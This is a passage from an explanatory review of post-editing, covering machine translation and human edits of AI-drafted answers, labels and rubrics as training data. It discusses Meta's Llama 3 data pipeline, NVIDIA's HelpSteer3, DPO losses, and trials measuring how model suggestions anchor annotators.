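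Daems and colleagues had found no such difference two years earlier. They collected 87 post-edited and 87 unassisted Dutch translations of short newspaper articles and showed the best of them to 174 readers, mostly students. The readers identified individual texts correctly almost exactly half the time. A classifier using the best combination of linguistic features reached 68% accuracy during development but got only 7 of 16 new texts right.

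The two results can be reconciled. Daems and colleagues' articles were each about 150 words long. If a text that short contains 100 different words, a 3% drop in variety removes three of them, which a reader would be unlikely to notice. Their post-editors also changed the drafts heavily, with an average edit rate of 52%. And 16 texts are too few to rule out a small difference.

Later studies suggest that reduced variety is the more consistent feature. In *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context*, Volkart and Bouillon (2022) found that post-edited texts from real English-to-French jobs had a poorer vocabulary and lower density. Schumacher (2025) also found less varied vocabulary, and grammar closer to the source, in texts that students post-edited into French, but no significant difference in density or sentence length. In *Are post-editese features really universal?*, Volkart and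 Bouillon (2023) found that four proposed features depended heavily on the language pair and the translation system. Post-editing therefore leaves no single pattern that a buyer could test for.

It is unclear whether readers mind the difference. In a 2015 survey of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada, 42% chose the unassisted version of a library text, 24% the fully post-edited version and 25% the lightly post-edited one. Daems and colleagues interpret this as a preference for human translation, while Toral combines the two post-edited groups and calls the result roughly even. Reduced variety can be an advantage in a technical manual, where the same part should have the same name throughout.

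### Machine drafts among the reference translations

Developers test translation systems by comparing their output with reference translations, which are supposed to show what a good human translator would write. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main shared evaluation and usually asks for references translated from scratch.

Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021), in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, found that the Czech reference for WMT 2020 was post-edited machine output. Their clue came from BLEU scores, which are based on how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference. A system that supplied the draft for the reference will have an unusually large BLEU lead over an equally good system, and the lead will shrink when researchers score both systems against a different reference. Kloudová and colleagues then read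 the sentences and found traces of editing, including machine errors the editor had left in.

Such references make scores less reliable even when no system is being compared with its own draft. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023), in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, replaced human references with machine translations in which professional evaluators had found no errors. They always took the reference from a system outside the comparison. They then checked how often each scoring method ranked two systems in the same order as people had:

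| Scoring method | Human references | Machine references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 73.8% | 64.7% |
| chrF (shared character sequences) | 74.1% | 61.4% |
| COMET (a model trained on human ratings) | 69.3% | 68.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so chrF lost about half of its advantage over chance. The machine references were correct but more literal. For "even in fresh air", the human translator wrote the German for "outdoors", while the machine translated "fresh air" word for word. Other systems get higher overlap scores when they make the same literal choice. COMET was less affected, perhaps because it was trained on human ratings. In a controlled experiment, Vamvas and colleagues found that training another scoring model on human ratings made it less sensitive to machine references. Real post-edits might do less harm than these unedited references, or more if the system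 that wrote the draft is also being evaluated.

Translations made from scratch can cause a milder version of the same problem, because they tend to follow the source closely. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) reports that, against a standard reference, an ordinary English to German system scored 39.4 BLEU and one designed to sound more natural scored 34.6. Against a heavily paraphrased reference, the more natural system won, as it should have, but only by 12.7 to 12.5.

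Some evaluators now use machine-made references openly. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a language model that uses the source document and information about candidate translations to write a final version for evaluating other systems. The paper calls this version a "pseudo-reference", so users at least know that a translator didn't write it.

### Fluent drafts from language models

Language models can produce more natural translations than earlier systems, which may make their errors harder to find. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) tested two French translations of a 594-word newspaper editorial, both by GPT-5. One prompt asked only for a translation, while the other also asked for varied vocabulary and natural French. Twelve master's students each edited one version, and two experienced translators recorded what happened to every error.

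| | Literal draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Errors left untouched | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Errors fully corrected | 30.6% | 15.2% |

The idiomatic draft started with seven fewer errors than the literal draft, but its editors left more uncorrected, about 17 on average compared with 15. In one sentence, GPT-5 had translated "European populations" as the French for "public opinion", and three of the six students didn't restore the missing "European".

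Students with the literal draft made more changes, some of which introduced new errors. The evaluators counted missed errors, failed corrections and new errors, and found about 27 problems per finished text with the literal draft and 22 with the idiomatic one, although some of the idiomatic draft's errors seemed more serious. Better drafts can therefore improve the final text while making the human check less effective.

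The difference in vocabulary between the drafts also remained after editing. The idiomatic version had 5.6% more lexical variety than the literal one before editing and 5.5% more afterwards, while the differences in sentence structure disappeared. These figures are rough, because the study used only one article and six students per draft. Results also varied widely between students. Among those with the literal draft, one missed less than a third of the errors and another missed about three quarters.

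### What should carry over to chatbot answers

Anchoring should also affect people who edit a chatbot's answers, because it doesn't depend on having a source text. They will probably keep many of the model's words and find errors harder to spot in more fluent drafts. Edit rates have the same limits here as in translation. A vendor that sets a minimum edit rate can tell whether annotators changed the draft, but not whether they checked it, and annotators can meet the minimum by swapping synonyms. If the edits are also used as preference data, with the corrected version as the better answer, a needless edit teaches the model a preference that nobody holds.

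The time savings are less likely to carry over. A translator has to read the source with or without a draft, and the source determines what the translation should say, so a draft mainly saves composing and typing. Someone answering a user's question has to decide what to say, and a draft adds claims to verify. This may partly explain why Meta's annotators took longer with drafts.

The gains in quality are uncertain for a similar reason. A translator can find an omission by comparing the draft with the source sentence by sentence, but an annotator has no equivalent text for checking a chatbot's answer. The closest case in translation is post-editing by people who can't read the source language. Green and colleagues cite two studies in which such editors improved machine translations but couldn't match bilingual translators, and were usually slower. An annotator who knows the subject is better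 placed, since expertise can replace some of what the source provides.

A source text helps only if the editor uses it. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite earlier research in which students largely ignored the source unless they had to read it first. A comparable rule for chatbot data would have annotators write down the main points of a good answer before they see the draft. Otherwise they may correct every sentence the model wrote without noticing that the draft left out the most important advice.

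## Editing text that a model has drafted

An annotator who corrects a chatbot's answer can produce two kinds of training data. The corrected answer is demonstration data, and the draft and corrected answer together are preference data, because the annotator presumably made the changes to improve the draft. Both can enter a dataset as human data even if the model wrote most of the words.

### How Meta turned edits into rankings

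Meta collected its data for Llama 3, a family of models released in 2024, in six rounds. Each round followed roughly these steps:

1. An annotator held a conversation with the models under development. For each prompt, two different versions wrote an answer.
2. The annotator picked the better answer and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better.
3. The annotator could then improve the chosen answer, either by editing it directly or by telling the model what to fix and letting it rewrite the text.
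4. Meta ranked the results as edited above chosen above rejected, and trained a reward model on these rankings.
5. The latest chat model wrote 10 to 30 new answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model selected the best. Meta used these answers for supervised fine-tuning, along with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data.
6. Meta trained the model further on recent preference pairs, but only those in which the annotator had called the winner better or significantly better.

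Step 3 allows edited answers that contain the annotator's own wording and ones that may contain none because the model did the rewriting. Both kinds are assisted labels and get the top rank.

Step 5 also limits how much the model directly imitates the annotators' writing. Most of the demonstrations are the model's own answers, so an edit affects the model mainly by changing which answers the reward model scores higher. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual fine-tuning data, and most of them were prompts.

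Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, has annotators edit model answers only after ranking them. Its three best models generate five answers to each prompt. Software removes answers that are too similar, and a language model scores the rest. Baichuan drops prompts whose answers all score well or all score about the same. Annotators rank the remaining answers, rate their helpfulness, fluency and safety, and highlight errors. They edit an answer only when even the best one isn't good enough, and the edited version goes into both the demonstration data and the preference data.

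Baichuan sometimes shows editors a model's critique alongside the model-written draft. In another variant, annotators list the typical defects in a sample of answers, and a model then finds and rewrites those defects in the remaining answers. These rewrites are model-generated labels unless a person checks each one.

Meta says only that "a portion" of its preference data includes an edited answer, and Baichuan gives no count of edited answers. Neither account shows how much text the editors typically changed.

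### What a model learns from an edited answer

Suppose a model drafts an answer about the houseplant with brown leaves, and an annotator corrects it:

- Draft: *The leaves are probably turning brown because the plant needs more water. Water it every day and keep it near a sunny window.*
- Edited: *The leaves are probably turning brown because the plant needs less water. Water it every week and keep it near a sunny window.*

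The edit reverses the advice but changes only 2 of the 23 words. The other 91% of the words still come from the model, as do the tone, the order of the points and the choice of topics, which includes water and light but not pests. Machine translations edited by translators also keep traces of the machine's language.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a high probability to every token in the finished answer. A token is a word or part of a word, and in this example each word can count as one. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is:

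L(fine-tuning) = − Σ log P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

Of the 23 terms in this sum, 21 are for words the model wrote. The correction still matters, because an unlikely token adds more to the loss than a likely one. If the model gives each of its own words a probability of 80% and each corrected word 5%, the two corrected words account for 56% of the loss. However, the formula doesn't include the draft, so the model gets no direct signal that "more water" was a mistake.

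Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Meta used in step 6, trains on both texts. It works without a separate reward model. If E is the edited answer and D is the draft, the loss is:

L(DPO) = − log σ( β × [ log(P(E) ÷ P₀(E)) − log(P(D) ÷ P₀(D)) ] )

P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns a difference in reward scores into a chance of being preferred. Here, an answer's score is how much more likely it has become since training began, multiplied by a constant β.

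At the start of training, the model's probabilities have not changed, so the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the edited answer and halves that of the draft, the loss falls to 0.626 with Meta's β of 0.1. The ten words before "more" and "less" are the same in both answers and follow the same text, so their probabilities cancel out. Training therefore focuses on the correction and what follows it.

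DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls more. Meta therefore added a fine-tuning term with a weight of 0.2 to keep up the probability of the preferred answer. It also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss, because including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that tokens shared by both answers receive conflicting signals, since training pushes their probability up in one and down in the other. An edited answer and its draft share far more tokens than two separately written answers do.

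### Translation edits as preferences

Translation companies typically publish the post-edit and discard the machine's draft. Berger and colleagues tested whether the draft is useful for training by keeping both texts and treating each pair as a preference for the post-edit. They argue that such preferences are more reliable than ordinary comparisons because the editor wrote one text specifically to improve on the other.

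They trained Tower-Base, an open multilingual language model, on 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian examples. Their preference loss resembles DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the two texts instead of widening it forever. They then measured how often the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the draft:

| Training | German test pairs | Russian test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.5% |
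| Fine-tuning on post-edits | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then a combined fine-tuning and preference loss | 69.3% | 68.4% |

The changes from fine-tuning alone are within the margin of error. Fine-tuning made the post-edits more likely, but it also made the uncorrected drafts more likely because the two texts are so similar. The model never saw the drafts during that training. In Russian, the likelihood of the drafts rose more than that of the post-edits.

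The combined method also produced the best translations. On a 100-point automatic quality measure, it scored 97.6 for German and 94.8 for Russian, compared with 97.0 and 93.6 for fine-tuning alone. Berger and colleagues used only automatic measures, and they used a related measure to decide when to stop training, so human readers might see a smaller improvement.

Editors left more than half of the Russian drafts unchanged. An unchanged draft can still serve as a demonstration, but only edited drafts provide a preference signal.

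*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for chatbot answers without asking people to rewrite them. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. The model that had written the answer then revised the disliked passages one at a time. This turned 277 answers into 1,303 pairs, each differing by a single revision.

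Human judges compared the resulting models, and the researchers rated them from the results with the Elo system used in chess. The untrained model scored 1,383. Fine-tuning on the finished answers did not improve the score (1,377), while training on ordinary comparisons between two answers raised it to 1,465 and training on the step-by-step revisions raised it to 1,634. Highlighting passages took annotators only 9% longer than making a simple comparison. The study used a small model and only four judges, but it suggests that the contrast between draft and revision can be more useful for training than the polished text.

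Near-identical pairs can also make training fail. CH-Wang and colleagues report that standard DPO sometimes caused "catastrophic degeneration" on the step-by-step revisions, so they used a different preference loss there. The model wrote all the text in the finished answers, and people contributed only criticism and praise.

Edits can also be used to train a reward model, as *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) did for writing quality. The texts this model selected had the best average ranking from experts in all three genres tested (fiction, nonfiction and marketing) and for both of the models that had written the texts.

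### HelpSteer3: one group criticizes, another edits

Editing involves finding what is wrong and fixing it. NVIDIA gave these two tasks to different people when it built the open dataset HelpSteer3 (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The prompts came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and more than a dozen other models wrote the answers.

The project involved over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries. Scale AI recruited annotators for general, science and coding questions, and a vendor called Translated recruited those for other languages. Three to five annotators assessed each answer, explaining in 2 to 10 sentences how helpful it was. NVIDIA kept the three assessments that agreed most and sent them to a separate group, who edited the answer to address the criticism. It excluded answers that most annotators found perfect, because they needed no editing, and those that most found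 unhelpful, because they needed a complete rewrite.

This produced 14,461 edited answers:

| Type of question | Edited answers | Average characters before | Average characters after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4,848 | 1,715 | 1,749 |
| Science and technology | 1,196 | 1,609 | 1,582 |
| Coding | 3,548 | 2,244 | 3,026 |
| Other languages | 4,869 | 1,141 | 1,050 |

Coding answers grew most, probably because editors added comments and explanations or handled cases that the draft had missed.

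NVIDIA banned annotators from using language models to write feedback or make edits, and both vendors took steps to enforce the ban. Models wrote all the drafts. The paper's subtitle calls the data "human-annotated", meaning that people wrote the feedback and made the edits. Llama 3.3 helped to clean the data by judging whether each editor's summary of the changes addressed each piece of feedback. NVIDIA then removed any feedback that the editor had apparently ignored.

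### Edits that ignored the feedback

Many early editors changed what they thought needed changing instead of following the feedback. NVIDIA had these answers edited again, and the dataset includes both a bad edit and a good one for 3,274 of them. On average, the bad edits shortened the answer by 122 characters, while the good ones lengthened it by about 33.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues blame the editors' incentives. Deleting text takes less effort than writing it, and an editor who admits that an answer has a serious problem has to fix it. The annotators who wrote the feedback had no such reason to overlook problems. When the researchers inspected a sample of disagreements, the feedback was right much more often than the editor.

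In one example, a user typed only "Tourism marriage", and the model described destination weddings in a list of eight points. One annotator wrote that some of the information was too generic, such as the point about "unique experiences". The good edit removed that point and added no words, so the finished demonstration is entirely the model's text. The bad edit also removed that point, but it deleted another about the local economy and added advice on vendor prices and on marrying legally at home first.

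The extra advice might be useful to a couple. NVIDIA labels an edit "bad" when the editor goes beyond the feedback, which doesn't always make the answer worse. This label suits NVIDIA's purpose of training a model to follow criticism. A company that wanted the best possible answer might prefer an editor who added something the critics had missed.

### The model that copied its input

NVIDIA used the data to train two models, one to write feedback and one to edit answers using that feedback. Unlike a chatbot, the editing model takes the original answer as part of its input. After supervised fine-tuning, it returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback identified clear problems. Every human edit in its training data had changed the answer.

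The researchers think the fine-tuning loss explains the copying. Human editors keep most of the original tokens, so a model that copies everything gets most tokens right. In the houseplant example, copying the draft would get 21 of 23 words right but leave the harmful advice in place.

To stop the model from copying text unchanged, NVIDIA trained a reward model on equal numbers of two types of comparison, good edits against bad edits and good edits against unchanged copies. Reinforcement learning with this reward model eliminated the copying. The effect on overall scores was small and mixed. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts whose answers a language model grades, the score rose from 86.4 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, it fell from 64.4 to 62.8.

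The complete system helped weaker models more. It raised Llama 3.3's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 74.8, but raised the score of NVIDIA's stronger model only from 85.0 to 87.0. Generating many answers, critiques and edits and selecting the best result increased the stronger model's score to 92.7. In a small blind test, people judged the larger system's answer better on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21.

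The written feedback, which shows why people made their edits, seems to have been important on hard questions. An editing model trained on the same edits without the feedback lowered the Arena Hard score slightly, from 85.0 for the unedited answers to 84.5.

NVIDIA then used the system to answer about 22,600 prompts and trained other models on the answers. Llama 3.3 scored 88.8 on Arena Hard after this training. The answers are generated labels, although the system's editing style comes from the human edits.

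### Meta's trial: when annotators keep a model's inventions

HelpSteer3 has no comparison group of people who answered the same prompts from scratch, so it can't show whether drafts improve human work. Meta's trial on image questions can show this because it included such a group. Wang and colleagues gave the same 714 image-question pairs to two groups of 10 annotators, so those with drafts couldn't choose easier questions. One group could request drafts from a model, while the other worked without one. Auditors then compared the answers without knowing which group had written them.

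Answers written with a draft were 39% longer, at 53 words instead of 38, and took 23% more time, at 436 seconds instead of 354. They won 26.0% of the comparisons on helpfulness and lost 22.9%, with the rest tied. On honesty, which meant accuracy, they won 15.9% and lost 15.6%. The averages hide large differences between types of question. In this table, the last two columns show the percentage of comparisons won with a draft minus the percentage lost:

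| Type of question | Questions | Words without → with draft | Seconds without → with draft | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 494 | 38 → 49 | 389 → 444 | 0 | +3.8 |
| Creative writing | 45 | 43 → 43 | 484 → 335 | +27.5 | +5.0 |
| Reading text in the image | 45 | 27 → 43 | 156 → 289 | +20.0 | +17.8 |
| Recognizing objects | 44 | 33 → 59 | 213 → 443 | +19.5 | −23.9 |
| Understanding the scene | 40 | 49 → 90 | 244 → 551 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
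| Suggestions | 46 | 35 → 79 | 268 → 490 | −11.4 | −6.8 |

Knowledge questions made up 69% of the trial, so they dominate the averages. If all six types counted equally, drafts would have lowered honesty by about 6 points instead of leaving it almost unchanged.

Annotators were told not to copy the drafts, but some included details that the model had invented. Drafts were often three to five paragraphs long, which gave annotators a lot of extra material to use. Answers grew most in the three types of question with lower honesty.

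Drafts saved time only on creative writing, which took 31% less time with them. It was also the only type in which answers didn't get longer. A likely reason is that a poem or caption contains few facts to verify, so the annotator can use whatever is good and ignore the rest.

Annotators reported that the drafts made the work less tiring and helped them identify things such as plants and landmarks. With drafts, however, answers on object recognition became more helpful but less accurate. An answer that names a specific plant looks more useful than one that describes "a green plant", even if the name is wrong.

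The trial has several weaknesses. Different people worked with and without drafts, four of the six question types had at most 45 questions each, and the annotators had never used the tool before. They might get faster with practice, and newer models probably invent fewer details. Meta recommended telling annotators to answer the question directly and to check every factual claim in the draft, which would improve accuracy but could take even longer.

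### When the editor knows more than the model

An edit can also be correct and still teach the model to invent things, if nothing in the model's input supports it. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied a commercial product that drafts medical notes from recordings of patient visits. Clinicians correct the notes before signing them. Across 30,000 visits, the researchers estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support.

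A clinician editing a drafted note might correctly add a test result that arrived later or something the patient said outside the recorded conversation. But the original recording doesn't contain that information. A model trained to produce the edited note from the recording can only learn to make up a plausible test result, because similar notes usually include one.

The real edits are private, so Jeong and colleagues tested the effect on simulated ones. They took 5,821 hospital stays from a public dataset and had three small models summarize them. GPT-5.5 then edited each summary to match the content and style of the one a clinician had written. Fine-tuning on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but added more unsupported statements. When the researchers reversed the unsupported and purely stylistic edits before fine-tuning, the models kept much of the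 improvement and stayed largely faithful to the records.

The simulation is only as realistic as GPT-5.5's edits. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and found them all reasonable, but that is a small sample. The same problem could also affect chatbot data. HelpSteer3 allowed annotators to check facts on the internet, so an editor could add a correct but obscure detail that the model has no access to.

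Companies have good reason to learn from users' edits, which they get without paying annotators. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, treat each edit as three signals. The edited text is a demonstration, the pair of texts shows a preference for the edited version over the draft, and the amount of editing is a quantity to minimize. A method that combined all three signals did better on two tasks than methods that used only one. The tasks came from earlier research with simulated users, whose edits are unlikely to include the outside knowledge that Jeong and colleagues found in real users' edits.

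### Model-drafted prompts and grading criteria

Models also draft the questions. For its coding data, Meta gave Llama 3 random snippets of code and had it write programming problems inspired by them. The model then wrote solutions, which software tested. Baichuan uses models to add constraints to existing prompts, such as a required format, and another model to check the result.

Baichuan also collects well-written essays, advertising copy and popular posts from public sources, and has a model write a prompt that each text could answer. The resulting demonstrations have human-written answers, which avoids the problem of annotators keeping a model's phrasing. However, each text's author never saw the prompt and may not have intended to answer it.

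A model can also do the editing, so "post-edited" no longer implies a human editor. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, describes how one system drafts a translation and a stronger language model post-edits it. An automatic scorer compares the two versions, and Cohere keeps the pair only if the edit improved the draft. Human post-edits are scarce and hard to produce in large numbers, according to the report.

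Experts often still make the final decisions on grading criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a common process in which a model drafts a rubric, experts refine it once, and LLM judges then apply it to as many answers as needed. A mistake in the rubric can do more harm than an expert's mistake in a single answer, because it affects every answer the judges grade with that rubric.

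*PPT-Eval* (2026), a test for AI agents that edit PowerPoint files, shows how much work refining a model's draft can take. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 drafted the rubrics. Six experts revised them, then exchanged them and revised them again, which took about 150 hours in total. The researchers then tested the rubrics on presentations of known quality for 30 of the tasks and found problems that both rounds of editing had missed.

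In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), software developers edited model-drafted rubrics for judging bug fixes. None of the drafts needed a complete rewrite, which the paper cites as evidence that they were a valuable starting point. Anchoring could also have contributed, since people rarely discard a draft that looks reasonable. The developers did remove factual errors from nine rubrics, including wrong explanations of the bug's cause.

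Missing criteria are probably harder to notice than wrong ones, as with objects in an image. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones, including rubrics for medical questions. The models' rubrics captured some of the general intent but missed the detailed criteria that came from clinical knowledge.

*Rubricon* (2026) presents an automatic method for improving rubrics but still recommends that experts always review and improve the results. It describes the time saved compared with writing rubrics from scratch as enormous, but that doesn't show whether the finished rubrics are as good. Testing this would take a trial like Meta's, in which some experts start from a draft, others start from nothing, and a third group compares the rubrics without knowing which is which.

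## Filling in labels and ratings before a person decides

Trials with an unassisted comparison group are easier to run on labels and ratings than on rubrics, because short answers are quick to collect and easy to compare. Several research teams have shown a model's answers to some annotators but not others. Some teams found that the suggestions saved time and barely changed the labels, while others found that they saved no time and changed the labels substantially.

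### Ways to show a suggestion

Suppose someone posts a photograph of the houseplant with brown leaves, and a friend comments "Have you tried repotting it?" An annotator has to say whether the comment asks a meaningful question, and a model has predicted "yes". The labeling tool can use this prediction in several ways:

- It can print "Suggested: yes" beside the comment and leave both boxes empty.
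- It can tick "yes" in advance.
- It can show a confidence score, such as 0.62, next to the answer.
- It can state the prediction and ask whether it is correct.
- It can show a written critique, such as "this is advice phrased as a question", and leave the verdict to the annotator.
- It can hide the prediction until the annotator has answered.

The main difference between pre-ticked and empty boxes is that a pre-ticked box takes more effort to reject than to accept. Accepting it takes no clicks, while an empty box takes one click for either "yes" or "no". Pre-ticked boxes also look the same however sure the model is. In Meta's classification tool, only the score beside the box distinguished a prediction of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

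All these designs produce assisted labels except the last, where the first answer is unassisted and only a later revision is assisted.

### Suggestions for subjective labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 online annotators to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Annotators could choose any of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal". Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

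One group of annotators saw no suggestions. A second saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text below the excerpt, a third saw the same text with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested answers already highlighted. Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81% to 87% in the three assisted groups. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and on 38% when the tool highlighted them.

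Annotators took longer with suggestions, averaging 54 seconds per excerpt without them, 66 seconds with highlighted answers and 78 or 79 seconds with text. However, the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were for every excerpt, which could have hidden a small time saving. They felt more confident in their work. They also did about as well as the unassisted group on questions that tested whether they understood the task, so they don't seem to have agreed with GPT-4 so often because they had stopped reading.

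The change in labels was large enough to alter a study's conclusions. Unassisted annotators found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which made data as common a motive as wanting to get back to normal. A health department could plan a different campaign depending on which labels it used.

### Why the model's score went up

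Researchers often grade a model's labels with the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key. Recall is the share of the answer key's labels that the model found. F1 is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model assigns 10 labels, and people working alone assign 8, of which 4 match the model's. The model's precision is 4 ÷ 10, its recall is 4 ÷ 8, and its F1 is 0.44. Now suppose people see the model's labels first and assign 10, of which 8 match. Precision, recall and F1 all become 0.8, although the model's output is the same.

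GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues used the unassisted labels as the answer key, and 0.79 when they used the assisted ones. The same change raised Llama 3.1's score from 0.44 to 0.79. Scoring a model against the assisted labels is circular because the people who wrote them had already seen the answers being graded.

Part of the increase could be genuine, since people overlook things and a suggestion can remind them. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) found signs of such oversights at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators mark what a short sentence reveals about its speaker. Compared with later expert-reviewed labels, the original ones were rarely wrong when they assigned an attribute but often missed about half the cases. Those figures exaggerate the problem, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which a model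 and the annotators had disagreed, and the guidelines had changed in the meantime. Even so, they show that unassisted labels aren't necessarily the better standard for judging accuracy.

An F1 score based on assisted labels can't show whether annotators used the suggestions to fix their own mistakes or copied the model's mistakes. Checking this requires an answer key from people, preferably experts, who haven't seen the model's output. Using one model for suggestions and testing another may not solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues graded Llama against GPT-4's labels, it scored 0.62, well above either model's score against labels from unassisted people. The two models seem to apply the labels similarly, so suggestions from one would probably raise the other's score too.

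### Checking answers that are right or wrong

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online annotators check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, a task with a definite answer. Each annotator saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the errors. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven, four of which were wrong.

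Half the annotators had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. These effects roughly canceled out, and accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the annotators' characteristics and time spent.

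That balance depends on how good the suggestions are:

share of errors = (share of suggestions that are wrong × share of those accepted) + (share that are right × share of those rejected)

In this experiment, 57% of the suggestions were wrong, so accepting them often introduced errors. If only 5% were wrong, rejecting correct suggestions would matter much more, and a typing requirement could improve accuracy. However, a larger share of the remaining errors would come from the model, and a model trained on the labels could learn them.

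Annotators caught most of the errors they could see in the table. They rejected 82% of suggestions with a misspelling or swapped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could find only by applying the definitions in the instructions. They spent 55 seconds on right suggestions and 54 on wrong ones, so a manager couldn't have used handling times to find the missed errors.

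Annotators whose first three suggestions were all wrong were not clearly better at catching later errors than those whose first three were right. Because every annotator saw suggestions, the experiment shows how people check them, but not whether people would have been more accurate without them.

### Faster work with similar labels

In Meta's classification trial, model suggestions saved annotators time without reducing measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues split 46 experienced annotators into two groups and had both label the same 1,187 comments on social media posts. One group saw pre-selected answers and confidence scores from a small Llama model, which Meta had fine-tuned on human labels for this task. That group took 12% less time, saving about 3 seconds per comment, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 5.7 seconds. Accuracy, measured against auditors' labels, was 96.3% without suggestions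 and 96.5% with them.

Overall accuracy is a weak test here because most of the characteristics were rare, and an annotator could be right most of the time by never choosing them. For emotional support, the unassisted group was 99.7% accurate but found none of the cases the auditors had marked. Suggestions improved some results for the rarer labels and worsened others. With suggestions, annotators found 67% of the meaningful questions instead of 46%, but only 40% of the comments they labeled informative were correct, down from 62.5%. Some labels were so rare that one or two comments could have changed the figures.

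According to the logs, annotators took longer on comments where their final answers differed from the model's, so the time savings probably came mainly from comments where the model suggested the answer they would have chosen anyway.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) studied surveillance footage, which is much more ambiguous. Eighteen university volunteers marked when each event started and ended, named it and said whether it was normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labeled five videos from scratch and five with a model's proposed segments. The suggestions cut the average time by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds, and 13 volunteers were faster with them.

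Pairs of annotators also agreed more when they saw suggestions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their consistency rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Much of this concerned timing. When annotators marked the same event, their end times varied 42% less. The variety of event labels hardly changed, at 1.17 with suggestions and 1.18 without. The researchers measured it with entropy:

H = −Σ p × log(p)

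Here, p is the share of a video's time slices that received a particular label. Entropy is zero if one label covers every slice, and it rises as the slices are spread more evenly across more labels.

This is weaker evidence of continued disagreement than it seems, because the formula pools every annotator's labels for the whole video. If everyone agrees that the first half is normal and the second half is abnormal, entropy is as high as two labels allow, even though nobody disagrees. Suggestions could therefore remove a lot of disagreement without lowering the entropy.

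The edit logs are more informative. Annotators relabeled half of the segments the model proposed and left only 24% unchanged, so they were not accepting everything. But they never deleted a segment, so the final annotations may include events that a person starting from nothing would not have marked. Gutiérrez and colleagues say the study was too small to rule out subtle anchoring.

### Why the trials disagree

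Model suggestions can anchor experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four international policy experts assigned topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute with suggestions, excluding one expert who was interrupted by other matters. Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4's precision was 44% when they worked without suggestions and 71% when they worked with them, and its recall rose from 58% to 80%.

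| Trial | Annotators | Task | Speed with suggestions | Labels with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | 410 online annotators | Themes in conversations | No faster | Overlap with GPT-4 doubled |
| Wang and colleagues | 46 experienced annotators | Traits of comments | 12% less time | Accuracy almost unchanged |
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | 18 volunteers | Events in videos | 23% less time | More consistent, especially in timing |
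| Choi and colleagues | 4 policy experts | Topics in interviews | More than twice as fast | Much closer to GPT-4's |

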